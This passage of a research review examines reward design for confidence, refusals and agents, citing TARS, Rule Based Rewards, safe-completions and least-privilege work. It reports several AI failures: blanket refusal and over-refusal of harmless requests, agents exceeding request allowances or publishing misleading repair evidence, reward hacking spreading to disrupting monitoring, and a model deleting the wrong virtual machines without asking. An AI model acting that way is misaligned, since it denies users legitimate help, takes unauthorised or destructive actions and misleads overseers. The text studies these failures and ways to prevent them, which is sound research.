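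Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The probability that a model gave to its chosen answer, which Kumaran calculated from the model's output, showed no such gap. In the four models that did not reason before answering, this probability also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

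If a model shows its answer whenever its stated confidence passes some threshold, that confidence will predict the choice very well even if it only estimates correctness, so the gap alone doesn't prove that it contains anything else. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer's probability could explain. In the models that did not reason first, what remained still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

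This is fairly strong evidence for those models, but weaker for reasoning models, because the probability of the final answer leaves out much of the uncertainty in the reasoning that led to it. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than that probability did in four of seven comparisons on reasoning models.

Kumaran tested general-purpose models, not ones trained with RLCR. A Brier reward compares each stated confidence with the actual result, so it may correct the bias, at least on questions like those in training. Repeating the test before and after RLCR training would show whether it does. Until then, a developer who uses stated confidence to decide when a model abstains should set the threshold using questions from the intended use that have known answers.

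## Rewards for refusing or helping with risky requests

A reward for factual questions can compare each answer with a known one. Decisions about refusal have no such reference answers, so developers write a policy on what the model may help with and use a grader to apply it. They must also choose which requests to train on, which, like the reward, affects how often the model refuses.

### Why rewarding harmlessness alone leads to blanket refusal

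If the reward measures only harmlessness, "I can't help with that" gets the highest possible score on every request. A careful and useful answer can at best equal that score, and sometimes scores lower because the grader finds something risky in it.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes TARS, a method that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about a request before answering. Early runs used only harmful prompts and a safety reward. The reward soon reached its maximum, but the responses became much shorter and the model also refused harmless requests, because none of the training prompts gave it a reason to comply.

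The final version of TARS therefore uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, a moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm. If s is the highest of these scores, the reward is

r = 1 if s < 0.1

r = 1 − s otherwise

On harmless prompts, a preference reward model scores how well the response does the task, so a refusal scores low. On both harmless and harmful prompts, the reward is zero if the response lacks the required reasoning format. The method depends on correct prompt labels. If someone labels a harmless chemistry question as harmful, a refusal earns the full reward.

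Human preference data can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI experiment in which annotators rated four responses to each safety-related prompt. These ratings made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, yet the first policy trained with that reward model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the data included a refusal rated as bad, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model had learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team added a low-rated refusal to every harmless prompt, and the next model no longer refused everything.

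### How the prompt mix sets the balance

Suppose a model reacts mainly to the word "kill" and can't yet distinguish questions about killing a computer process from questions about killing a person. Let m be the harmful share of these prompts, C the cost of complying with a harmful one and W the cost of refusing a harmless one. Complying with all of them costs mC per prompt on average, and refusing them all costs (1 − m)W. Refusal is therefore the better policy when

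(m / (1 − m)) · (C / W) > 1

The incentive to refuse depends on each penalty multiplied by the share of training prompts it applies to, so doubling the number of harmful prompts for each harmless one has the same effect as doubling the penalty for harmful compliance. Suppose some harmful and harmless prompts look alike to the model, and the penalties for complying with a harmful prompt and refusing a harmless one are equal. If 60% of these lookalikes are harmful in training, the model should refuse all of them, even if 99% of those it later receives from users are harmless.

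Under GRPO, the mix of prompts may be a more dependable control than the values of C and W. When the responses to a prompt earn only two different rewards, normalisation removes the effect of C and W, and the balance between refusing and helping depends on how many prompts of each kind the developer includes.

Kim and colleagues found the expected trade-off when they trained models on 2,000 prompts and varied the harmful share from 10% to 90%. With a larger harmful share, the models resisted more attacks but refused more harmless requests and reasoned at less length. Mu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer.

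The developer's choice of harmless prompts also matters. A request to describe the mood of a poem is too far from anything dangerous to teach the model where to start refusing. TARS includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, and adding them reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, to models learning to associate certain phrases in harmful prompts with refusal. The closer a harmless request was in meaning to these phrases, the more often models refused it. Training on harmless requests that resemble the phrases substantially reduced over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to pretraining, during which the model comes to represent harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes in similar ways.

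Correct labels may therefore not be enough to prevent over-refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) found that parameter updates from harmful prompts also push the model towards refusing harmless prompts that resemble them. Its method prevents updates from the harmless prompts from moving in the directions that harmful prompts use, and trains the model to represent the two kinds of prompt differently. Relative to the next-best method, it improved results by up to 14% on over-refusal and up to 1.2% on safety.

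### Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues designed Rule Based Rewards (RBR) so that they could update a safety reward without collecting new human ratings whenever the safety policy changed. The method starts from this policy, which assigns a type of response to each kind of request. A request for help with a crime calls for a brief apology and a refusal. A message about wanting to harm oneself calls for sympathy and encouragement to seek help, without describing methods. A harmless question about a sensitive subject calls for a full answer.

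The team turned these requirements into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "contains disallowed content". A language model acts as the grader and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. From these, the method also calculates the probability that the response belongs to each of five classes, which range from ideal to disallowed. The total reward is

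R = R_helpful + Σ wₖφₖ

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φₖ is one of the 18 to 23 probabilities used for that type of request, and wₖ is its weight.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and a response that complied. Whenever response a should rank above response b, the fit tries to reduce

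max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1 point. For example, if the helpfulness model gives a dangerous answer 2 points and a brief refusal −1, the rules must add at least 4 more points to the refusal's score than to the dangerous answer's. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to tune the grader's instructions.

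The weights can be fitted or set by hand. With fitted weights, a medium-sized model answered 93.7% of harmless requests, and 94.5% of its responses were free of disallowed content. With hand-set weights, these figures were 90.3% and 96.2%. Making the hand-set weights ten times larger gave 87.7% and 98.6%, so larger weights made the model more cautious.

The next table compares three large models. The first two columns and the F1 score come from human evaluators. The last column gives an automatic grader's results on 790 prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. These prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

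| Training | Free of disallowed content | Harmless requests answered | F1 | WildChat: free of disallowed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| RBR | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is low if either rate is low. RBR has the highest score, but F1 makes the helpfulness-only model look safer than it is. Judging from the published percentages and standard errors, the first column covers all of the roughly 330 prompts, about 270 of which are harmless. If all the violations were among the other 60 or so prompts, the helpfulness-only model broke the policy on about a third of them and the RBR model on about a seventh.

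The WildChat results show the drawback of moving from human safety data to RBR more clearly. Disallowed content rose from 0.2% to 4% of responses, while the over-refusal rate in the human evaluation fell from 15.3% to 3%. RBR is better by F1, which weights the two rates equally, but a developer who considers harmful compliance much worse than over-refusal might prefer the model trained on human data.

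Grader size matters mainly for harmless requests. The table shows how often graders of four sizes judged a proposition correctly and how often the combined reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one.

| Grader | Propositions judged correctly | Ranking errors, model should refuse | Ranking errors, model should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 44% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
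| Medium | 75% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 94% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

A weak grader can still lead to good rankings of refusals, partly because the fitted weights compensate for consistent mistakes. Judging an answer is harder than judging a refusal because the grader has to decide whether the answer is complete, accurate and free of disallowed content. In training, policies were about equally safe with graders of every size tested, but they refused fewer harmless requests when the grader was larger. The large grader was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the medium one was trained with about 0.5% as much compute. A small grader built today may do better than these did, but a developer who wants to save money on grading should first check its errors on harmless requests.

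### Safe-completions

RBR adds the rule score to the helpfulness score, so a high helpfulness score can still outweigh the rule score on a prompt unlike those used to fit the weights. Its first step is to determine from the prompt whether the model should comply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed both features for GPT-5.

Their example of the older approach is a pair of prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered the neutrally worded prompt and flatly refused the one that sounded more suspicious. If the details are dangerous, neutral wording should not make them safe to give.

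Safe-completion training judges the response instead. In the RL stage, the reward is

r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully follows the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for minor or borderline ones. The helpfulness score h rewards doing what the user asked, and also explaining a refusal well and offering useful alternatives.

Under the plain product rule, a flat refusal and a fully harmful answer both get zero reward. Giving credit for alternatives raises the reward for a refusal that offers them. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous request gets h = 1 and s = 0.1, a general overview gets h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a refusal with alternatives gets h = 0.4 and s = 1. Their rewards, h × s, are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.4, so the model should learn to give the overview, or to refuse and offer alternatives if even an overview would break the policy.

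This credit also determines how cautious the model becomes. If the best available refusal is completely safe and has helpfulness hᵣ, an answer with helpfulness h earns more than the refusal only when

s > hᵣ / h

A fully helpful answer therefore needs a safety score above 0.4 if hᵣ is 0.4, and above 0.7 if hᵣ is 0.7. If the helpfulness grader scores polite refusals too high, the model would go back to over-refusing, only more politely, but if it scores them near zero, answers with fairly serious safety violations would earn more reward than refusals.

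The product also depends on how the written policy defines "safe", and OpenAI revised that policy. Under the old policy on illegal activity, the model refused any prompt that asked for instructions or closely resembled such a request. Under the new policy, the decision depends on whether the response would make harm materially easier to carry out. For instance, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not targeted and actionable help. It should still refuse a user who clearly states a wish to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

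Before RL, an SFT stage teaches the model to reason about the policy and choose between a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI shows a reasoning model the policy with each prompt, collects its reasoning and answer, then trains on them without the policy text.

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on two pairs of models. The controlled pair resembled o4-mini and differed only in safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in design, training data and general ability. Each model wrote four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Automatic graders labelled every response safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. The table compares the safe-completion model in each pair with the model trained to refuse.

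| Request | Controlled pair: safety | Controlled pair: helpfulness | Production pair: safety | Production pair: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Slightly higher | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Slightly higher | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Over 1 point higher | 10 points higher | Much higher |

Dual-use requests seem legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose. The controlled pair gives better evidence about the training method than the production pair, and safety in the controlled pair improved mainly on these requests. The production pair's gains of 9 and 10 percentage points may be due in large part to GPT-5's other improvements. The controlled comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the product rule either, because the SFT examples changed along with the reward.

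The large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests is less worrying than it sounds, because a model can gain a point or two by refusing more constructively, without giving any of the information the user wanted. On the 1-to-4 scale, a flat refusal gets 1, general safety advice gets 2 and a concrete alternative gets 3. However, the controlled safe-completion model became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were probably of low severity.

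Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, using their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they considered 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They considered 90% of GPT-5's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

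A reward that falls with the seriousness of a violation should make the remaining failures milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the controlled models were equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about 0.5 points. In the production pair, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also produced fewer unsafe responses.

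### Separate rewards for reasoning and answers

Safe-completion training scores only the final response. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, also reward the reasoning that leads to it. They suspected that safety reasoning often only justifies a decision the model has already made. When they gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models, the models rarely considered in detail what a harmful response would involve. When their reasoning did become harmful, their answers usually did too.

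Their method, SEAR, trains a model to explore the dangerous reading of a request and still answer safely. They expected this to help it recognise when a request is only superficially alarming. SEAR starts from the SFT model used for TARS and trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. If H is the highest harm score from a moderation service, the rewards on a harmful prompt are

reasoning: min(H(reasoning), 0.3)

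answer: 1 − H(answer)

Harmless prompts have a single reward for helpfulness, which also discourages refusal.

At first, Kim and Kumar added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole response. The answers soon became about as safe as they could be, so most of the remaining differences between responses were in the reasoning. GRPO's normalisation probably made this worse, since it enlarges those differences. The reasoning became far more harmful than intended, and the change spread to ordinary requests, where the answers became less helpful. According to Kim and Kumar, this increased over-refusal.

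They then skipped responses whose answers already had the highest safety score, but this had the opposite effect. In the starting model, safe answers usually followed safe reasoning, so rewarding the whole response for a safe answer also discouraged the exploration they wanted.

Suppose response A earns 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.5 for its answer, while response B earns 0 and 0.9. The totals are 0.8 and 0.9, so training on the total makes every part of B more likely and every part of A less likely, including A's exploratory reasoning. SEAR normalises the two rewards separately and applies each only to its own part of the response, so training reinforces the reasoning from A and the answer from B.

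The evaluation combined the share of attacks that a model resisted, a, with the share of alarming but harmless requests that it answered, b.

| Model and reward | Combined score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, answer reward only | 0.892 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, both rewards applied to the whole response | 0.910 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, separate rewards (SEAR) | 0.930 |
| TARS, 7 billion parameters | 0.909 |

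SEAR has the highest combined score, even against a larger model. But that score is a quadratic mean, √((a² + b²)/2), which favours uneven rates over even ones with the same average. A model with rates of 100% and 80% scores 0.906, while one with 90% on both scores 0.900. A model that refuses everything and resists every attack would still score 0.707, although its F1 would be zero. The two rates are therefore more informative than the ranking. The model with a shared reward also ranked above the one with only an answer reward, so the shared reward's training problems did not give it the worst overall result.

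In another test, the researchers replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text written by a different model. On two sets of harmful prompts, SEAR's answers had average safety scores of 0.90 and 0.82. The model with only an answer reward scored 0.87 and 0.77, and the one with a shared reward scored 0.89 and 0.80. Most of SEAR's gain over the answer-only model seems to come from rewarding harmful exploration, and a smaller part from separating the rewards.

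A model trained this way writes harmful material in its reasoning by design, but these evaluations score only the answer. Anyone who can read the reasoning may find harmful material that was left out of the answer. The method is therefore a poor fit for products that show users the reasoning and for models with downloadable weights.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for safety

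Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, in *Beyond SFT* (December 2025), instead treat harmful reasoning as a risk to reduce. They compare SFT and RL on the same safety prompts. The SFT models learned to imitate reasoning and answers from the STAR-1 dataset, while the RL models generated their own, which a general preference reward model scored.

The table shows two safety tests, on which higher scores are better, and accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond).

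| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, none | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| The same, SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| The same, RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% | 59.8% |
| The same, RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% | 58.3% |

RL had the highest safety scores for both models and generally preserved reasoning ability, though its advantage over SFT was modest. The choice of SFT data made a larger difference. Training Qwen3-8B on another dataset, SafeChain, lowered its AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49.

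These results don't show whether RL made the models better at recognising harmful requests or just more likely to refuse. AIR-Bench counts a refusal as safe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, and Jia and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. RL also used information that SFT did not, because an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored every response.

The study also measured how uncertain the models were at words such as "wait" and "but", where reasoning can change direction. On harmful prompts, average uncertainty fell from 0.24 bits to 0.09 after RL and to 0.12 after SFT. RL made the models safer while reducing exploration, whereas SEAR increased exploration. A model evidently doesn't need to explore harmful ideas to become safer. Only Kim and Kumar tested whether exploration helps a model avoid over-refusal.

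The TARS experiments provide better evidence about the trade-off because they also measured refusals of harmless requests. Kim and colleagues compared TARS with SFT and DPO on the same prompts and found that TARS gave the best balance at every prompt mix. Changing the mix had little effect on the SFT and DPO models, so a developer using those methods would have less control over the trade-off. Kim and Kumar likewise found that SFT on examples of harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer did worse than SEAR.

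SFT still affects what RL can achieve. When Kim and colleagues ran a longer SFT stage with a higher learning rate before RL, the final models covered a narrower range of trade-offs and did worse overall. They attribute this to less varied responses after heavy SFT. A model that has learned to refuse nearly always also gives RL few helpful answers to reward.

The TARS results are less clear about whether harmful and harmless prompts need different rewards. Using a single preference reward for both gave a similar trade-off, though over a narrower range. Separate rewards mainly helped by letting the developer choose a more cautious model when needed.

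### How much harmful compliance is acceptable

By 2026, developers were reporting very low rates of over-refusal. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on a model that Anthropic released in February, gives a refusal rate of 0.04% for harmless requests with rich context. Anthropic noted in May that Claude Opus 4.8 tended towards "over-elaborate refusals". Its later report on Claude Opus 5 describes over-refusal rates among the lowest of any recent model and consistently harmless responses to single harmful requests. These sources describe finished models, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the reward, the prompt mix or better general understanding.

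Low averages can hide problems in particular fields. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security weaknesses in their own product. The tool found a simple flaw, but Anthropic's safeguards then interrupted the work. Applying for an exemption meant providing identification and waiting several business days, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer argues that such restrictions mainly obstruct defenders, because criminals can use open models with the safeguards removed. A separate filter may have caused the interruption, in which case a different reward would not have prevented it.

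There is a serious argument for accepting more harmful compliance. Most people who ask about security, drugs or violence have legitimate reasons, and refusing them can cause harm, such as leaving a security flaw unrepaired. Refusing also does little to stop an attacker when the information is freely available elsewhere. The argument is weaker when the restricted model is more capable than the alternatives, since it may then give attackers help they could not get from an open model.

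Those who favour more caution can point out that attackers can try again. If a model complies with 4% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once. Harmless users can also rephrase their requests, so a wrongful refusal often only delays them, whereas a developer cannot take back dangerous instructions. The worst outcomes, such as those in biology, could also be so severe that even a very low rate of harmful compliance is too high.

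The RBR results allow a rough estimate of when RBR is better than human safety data. Compared with human safety data, RBR raised harmful compliance by 3.8 percentage points on WildChat's unsafe prompts and lowered over-refusal by 12.3 points in the human evaluation. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, another 100 are harmless but sound dangerous, and the model never refuses the rest. RBR would then produce about 4 more harmful responses and 12 fewer wrongful refusals, so it would be better only if a harmful response were less than about 3 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If 1,000 requests were harmless but sounded dangerous, the limit would rise to about 32 times.

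Part of the disagreement is therefore about facts, such as who uses the model, what they ask and what attackers can obtain elsewhere. The rest is about how to weigh very different harms, and the answer can differ by subject. A ratio of 32 might be acceptable for questions about shoplifting but far too low for questions about biological weapons. Separate limits for each subject would reflect this better than one overall balance, if the grader can reliably tell the subjects apart.

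## Rewards for agents: shortcuts, permissions and penalties

An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. It may take hundreds of steps before it reports a result, and the user may have forbidden some of the actions it could take. An agent can be too willing and exceed its permissions, or too cautious and give up on work it could have done or ask for approval so often that it saves the user little time. The usual reward is based only on the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests, so it doesn't penalize the agent for breaking the user's limits along the way.

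### When a forbidden shortcut pays

Suppose an agent finishes a task 60% of the time if it stays within its permissions, and 90% of the time if it uses an account that the user told it to leave alone. With a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, the shortcut earns 0.3 more on average, so RL makes the agent more likely to take it. This happens even if the verifier makes no mistakes, because the agent does finish more tasks.

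A penalty λ for violations can reverse the balance if a checker detects them. If the checker catches a share d of violations, the shortcut earns 0.9 − dλ on average. This is less than 0.6 when

λ > 0.3 / d

| Share of violations caught | Smallest sufficient penalty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 1% | 30 |

Under GRPO, a larger penalty may not make up for poor detection, although in principle it does. However large the penalty, a single caught response in a group of eight gets an advantage no lower than −2.65. If half the responses take the shortcut and the checker catches 1% of them, about 96% of groups contain no caught violation, and in those groups the shortcut gets a higher reward on average. No penalty is large enough to outweigh the effect of those groups. Subtracting only the mean removes the limit on the advantage, but the training signal against the shortcut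 then comes entirely from a few enormous updates.

False alarms put an upper limit on the penalty. Suppose the checker catches 10% of violations and also flags 5% of the runs that stay within the permission. The penalty must now exceed 6 to make the shortcut worse than the permitted route. But an agent that stops immediately earns 0 and never triggers an alarm, so stopping becomes its best choice when the penalty exceeds 12. With a false-alarm rate of 7%, no penalty makes the permitted route the best choice.

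### Training with known shortcuts

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested a violation penalty on tasks with a known incentive to break the rules. In each task, the agent can reach the goal within its permissions, but some forbidden course of action earns more reward than any permitted one. A program confirms both properties by running example solutions. The software allows actions that the agent's instructions forbid.

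The study covers more than 800 tasks of eight kinds. In one kind, the agent completes jobs partly by sending requests to an external service, up to a fixed allowance. It can get more real work done by exceeding the allowance without permission. In another kind, the agent repairs software and publishes evidence that the repair works. It can raise its score without doing the real work by publishing evidence that does not apply to the current version.

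Shen trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. One received only the task reward, while the other also lost 1 point if its action history contained any violation, even one it later corrected. An ideal policy will avoid violations if the penalty exceeds the gap between the best forbidden reward and the best permitted one. In one of the study's examples, these rewards are 0.91 and 0.87, so a penalty of 1 is far larger than the 0.04 gap.

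The table shows the results for the task with the request allowance. Each figure comes from 48 attempts at 24 tasks that were not in the training data.

| Measure | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small allowance: safe completion | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Small allowance: useful work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Large allowance: useful work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

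Safe completion means reaching the task's minimum goal without a violation. With the small allowance, all three models reached that goal in every attempt, so their safe completion differs only because of violations.

With the small allowance, the penalty barely changed useful work from the starting model's level, and the difference of 0.014 could easily be chance. With the large allowance, useful work rose clearly, almost to the level of the model trained only on the task reward. The penalty therefore did not make the agent overcautious in general. It used the additional allowance in 93.8% of attempts, compared with 68.8% for the starting model. In one pair of otherwise identical tasks, it sent 9 requests under the small allowance and 17 under the large one, staying within the limit both times.

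The software-repair task gave a less favourable result. Training on the task reward alone reduced real repair work from 0.926 to 0.208, as the model learned to publish misleading evidence instead. The model trained with the penalty committed no violations in 96 attempts, but its repair work under the wider permission was 0.813, below its starting level. Whether useful work can increase under a penalty seems to depend on the task.

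### Mixed training data and late penalties

Shen found that putting such conflicts in fewer training tasks delayed profitable violations but did not prevent them. After the same amount of training on the task reward, 18.8% of attempts under the small request allowance included a profitable violation when a quarter of the training tasks contained a conflict, compared with 81.3% when every task did. When training on the 25% mixture continued to 128 updates, the rate reached 97.9%.

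Adding the penalty later also worked less well than using it from the start. Shen continued training a model that had already learned the shortcuts. On the request task, the model broke the rules in 44 of 48 attempts after more training with the task reward alone, and in 34 after more training with the penalty added.

A possible explanation is that the penalty has no effect under GRPO when every response in a group breaks a rule. This happens in about half of groups of eight at a violation rate of 44 in 48, but almost never at the starting model's rate of 27%.

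Some of the penalty's benefit also carried over to new situations. In a set of release tasks, the owner changed the rules for evidence and approval while the agent was working. The starting model completed the tasks safely 67% of the time, compared with 53% after training on the task reward alone and 89% after training with the penalty. When the owner also withdrew a permission and later granted a different one, the rates were 42%, 45% and 56%, and the agent trained with the penalty still broke a rule in 44% of attempts.

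Shen did not test larger models, other penalty sizes or a checker that misses violations. The last omission matters most for real use because the simulated tasks record every relevant action and rule, while a company's records may not include what a user permitted, particularly if the user never wrote it down.

Shen's penalty applies only once, so an agent that has already broken a rule loses no further reward by breaking another. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) instead defines a reward of u − λv, where u is 1 for success and v is the number of tool calls that a permission checker would deny. Counting violations gives the agent a reason to avoid further ones after the first, but it penalizes two trivial violations more than one serious one. The method avoids choosing λ by using u and v separately. In one version, it applies SFT to the agent's own successful runs that contain no denied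 calls.

### Wider misalignment from reward hacking

Reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend, can also affect behaviour outside the training tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit weaknesses in coding tests later misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. The models had learned about the exploits from a prompt or artificial documents before they went through RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training.

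Outsiders cannot repeat this exactly without Anthropic's models and training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom therefore reproduced the design at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Their programming tasks contained three known ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

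In one setup, the prompt described these exploits and included an instruction not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings. In the other, the models learned about the exploits from roughly 70,000 artificial documents. Both Olmo 3 models then learned to hack during RL, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Wider misalignment was much less consistent. With the document method, the highest average rate of misaligned behaviour over six tests was 12.8%, from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Most of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, on which the rate was 65%. On three others it was between 2.5% and 5.5%. Training on the documents had made two of the four models more misaligned before RL began, so the reward cannot explain all of the effect in those models.

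As a control, the team ran the same RL with the exploits disabled. In the prompted setting, most of the models that could hack did worse than this control on Frame Colleague and on a test of whether they would disrupt monitoring. If the developer knows about a loophole, closing it is therefore the most direct remedy.

It is less clear that a KL anchor helps. With the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, a stronger anchor was associated with less misalignment, but the model still hacked. Its written reasoning also more often gave the false appearance of solving the problem, which would make the hacking harder to notice. With the 7-billion-parameter model in the prompted setting, misalignment averaged 4.0% without an anchor and 4.3% with the strongest one.

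Shen's results show that an agent readily learns a violation that increases its reward and may repeat it in similar tasks. The replication shows that reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere, but the extent varies greatly between models and tests.

### Rewards for asking first

An agent that is unsure of its permission can ask. Suppose an action is worth 1 if the user wants it and costs C if the user doesn't, and let p be the probability that the user wants it. Acting earns p − (1 − p)C on average. If asking costs the user k in time and attention and always brings a clear answer, asking earns p − k. Asking is therefore better than acting when

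1 − p > k / C

With k = 0.05, the agent should ask before deleting a database (C = 50) if the chance that the user would object is above 0.1%. Before renaming a draft (C = 0.2), it should ask only if that chance is above 25%. If the reward leaves out k, the agent should ask whenever it has any doubt.

*When and What to Ask* (2026) penalizes both kinds of mistake. Each training conversation begins with a deliberately degraded request, paired with a checklist of points to clear up.

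| Turn | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last | Answers too early | −2 |
| Before the last | Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about at least one point | 0.8 |
| Before the last | Asks about every point | 1 |
| Last | Answers correctly | 1 |
| Last | Answers wrongly | −1 |
| Last | Is still asking | −2 |

The penalty for still asking at the end is twice that for a wrong answer, which discourages endless questions. But if a developer sums the rewards across turns, two questions that each cover one point earn 1.6, while a single question covering both earns 1, so the model would gain by asking about each point separately.

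Some rewards also depend on whether a question was needed. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives a bonus for seeking clarification when a query is ambiguous, but none for refraining when it is clear. When the model can't tell whether a query is ambiguous, this favours asking more than equal bonuses would. A separate term scores how informative each question is. It provides no signal when none of the sampled responses contains a question, so a model that never asks would first need SFT or some other way to get it to start asking.

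For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) filters out sets of questions that are mostly redundant or generic. Its final reward gives equal weight to avoiding redundancy, avoiding generic questions, asking what users can answer and asking what matters to the task. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains agents to question users before a long research task, penalises repeated questions. It also measures the share of an agent's questions that match something the user wants, which helps track wasted ones. A relevant question can still take up more attention than its answer is worth, so a developer would need to measure the number of questions as well as their quality.

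Asking for permission raises the same problem of balance. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trains agents to use no more access than a task requires. Its reward is a weighted sum that gives up to 0.80 for the task itself and up to 0.10 for correctly escalating a decision. It deducts up to 0.75 for attempting an action that the system blocks, up to 0.20 for excess access and up to 0.12 for reading forbidden data. These limits assume that each measure runs from 0 to 1.

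These weights deter blocked actions well but forbidden reading poorly. An agent that finishes the task after a severe blocked action earns only 0.05, while one that finishes by reading forbidden data earns 0.48, even after the maximum deduction for excess access. Escalating without finishing earns 0.10, unless the task score also gives credit for escalation. A gate that withholds the task reward after a forbidden read would remove the incentive to read forbidden data instead of escalating.

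### OpenAI's training of agents

In 2026, OpenAI described several attempts to keep its agents within users' requests, but it did not publish the reward values. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) gives the most specific account. OpenAI's coding models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while they were working. During RL, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the agent for not undoing them.

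In its next generation of models, OpenAI tried to preserve this care while giving the agent more independence and fewer cautious instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. Both models scored 0.44 for completing the task correctly without overwriting anything. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely went beyond users' intentions, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5. In one case, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it ran the clean-up on three others without asking.

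An agent that has lost track of a limit needs help remembering it more than it needs a stronger incentive to obey, such as a penalty. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. Training a long-running model to remember its instructions helped it follow them for longer.

OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions across many tasks when training GPT-6 Astra, released in September. It also trained the model to follow a confirmation policy, which is written rules on when to pause for the user's approval. The table, from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), shows how often agents caused unintended outcomes in deliberately difficult office tasks.

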